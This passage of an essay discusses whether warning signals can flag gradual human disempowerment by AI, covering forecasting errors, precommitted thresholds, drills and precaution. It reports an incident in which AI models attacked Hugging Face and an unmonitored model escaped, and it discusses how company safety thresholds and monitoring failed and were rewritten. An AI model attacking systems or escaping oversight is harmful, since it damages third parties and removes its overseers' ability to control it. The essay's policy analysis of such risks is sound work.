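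Warning signals have appeared before some abrupt changes in real systems but not others. When Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake in Michigan, warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. But Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no such warning before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age and concluded that chance fluctuations had triggered them. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found that share prices became more variable before major crashes but didn't show slower recovery.

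False alarms happen too. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching a threshold and selected those that collapsed by chance. Many of these showed apparent warning signals. Researchers who study only famous collapses can likewise make the method look better than it is.

Gradual disempowerment might give no such signal even if the method worked perfectly. The market-share curve has no threshold at which the system suddenly gives way. The machine-run firms' advantage is the same at a 1% share as at 50%, so recovery from disturbances need not change before the point of no return. If change is fast, there may not be time to collect enough data. Twenty yearly figures give the correlation only to within about 0.2 either way, and with a 20% advantage, collecting them would take most of the time available. Monthly figures would help, but only for disturbances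 that last longer than a month or two.

### Is the process still slow?

Recent forecasters expected machines to improve far faster than Butler or Turing did, but most were still too cautious. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly.

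Todd's predictions were bolder than most. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would make that forecast nearly 28 years too late. That error would be almost as long as the entire response in the worked example.

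These forecasts are about ability, but whether a warning is useful depends on how fast influence shifts to machines. The evidence that this is happening quickly is weaker. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or total output by now, and he finds none. He estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, more than most people had predicted. But Harvard's tracker had AI in use during 5.3% of working hours in August 2026. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they don't show everyday use taking off when the mathematics scores did. Revenue grew faster. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

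So very long periods are no longer a safe assumption, though they remain possible. Suppose a government thinks a 2% advantage and a 20% advantage are equally likely, which would mean a period of 230 years or 23 years. The average is about 126 years, so a response that takes 30 years looks fast enough, but it has a 50% chance of coming too late. The government would do better to plan for the fast case and relax if progress turned out to be slower.

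### Deciding before the alarm

A threshold agreed in advance could remove the longest stage of the response. If people decided beforehand what they would do at 1%, they would need five years to detect the trend and ten to act. Even with a 20% advantage, they would finish eight years before the halfway mark.

OpenAI had a threshold of this kind when its models attacked Hugging Face. In its Preparedness Framework, it had promised to "halt further development" of any model with "critical" hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer asked whether the models in the attack met this threshold and got no answer. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and paused some of the work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

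Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might have crossed the line and announced that the company was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

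The threshold evidently did some good, since a company under heavy competitive pressure slowed down within weeks. But a threshold can't help if nobody is measuring, and a company that writes its own rule can rewrite it when the rule starts to hurt its business. Agreements between states are harder to change but can lapse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The paper suggests that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and describes an alternative called confidence-building measures, in which countries share information about their systems without agreeing to give anything up. Sharing information would at least speed up detection.

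On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. These limits still apply to what machines can do. A threshold for human influence might, for example, require a hospital to stop extending its treatment software once doctors catch fewer than 60% of planted errors.

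Regular drills without AI preserve skills and measure recovery directly, because each drill is a deliberate shock. If a hospital needs two days to get back to normal after a drill in 2027, four in 2029 and eight in 2031, its managers can act on that trend even if they disagree about superintelligence. Drills also train people to respond. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. But a drill in one hospital can't show whether a whole country could manage without AI.

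Precaution goes further still and drops the wait for detection. The usual test is whether the expected loss is greater than the cost of preventing it:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that a measure prevents a loss *L*, and *C* is the measure's cost. If paid ambulance dispatchers and a radio channel cost a region $5 million a year and give a 1% chance each year of avoiding a $1 billion disaster, the expected saving is $10 million a year. The region should pay, even though the spending probably won't prevent a disaster in any given year.

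This test works badly for permanent losses because *L* then has no obvious limit, so the formula can justify almost any precaution, including a ban on software that finds cancers. Precautions can also be hard to undo. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might need inspectors with wide powers over every data centre, and those powers could outlast the danger.

Collingridge answered his own dilemma by favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. Following this advice, a government might pay to keep the last human-run benefits office in each region open for another five years, then review the evidence. If the fears proved groundless, it would have lost five years of salaries.
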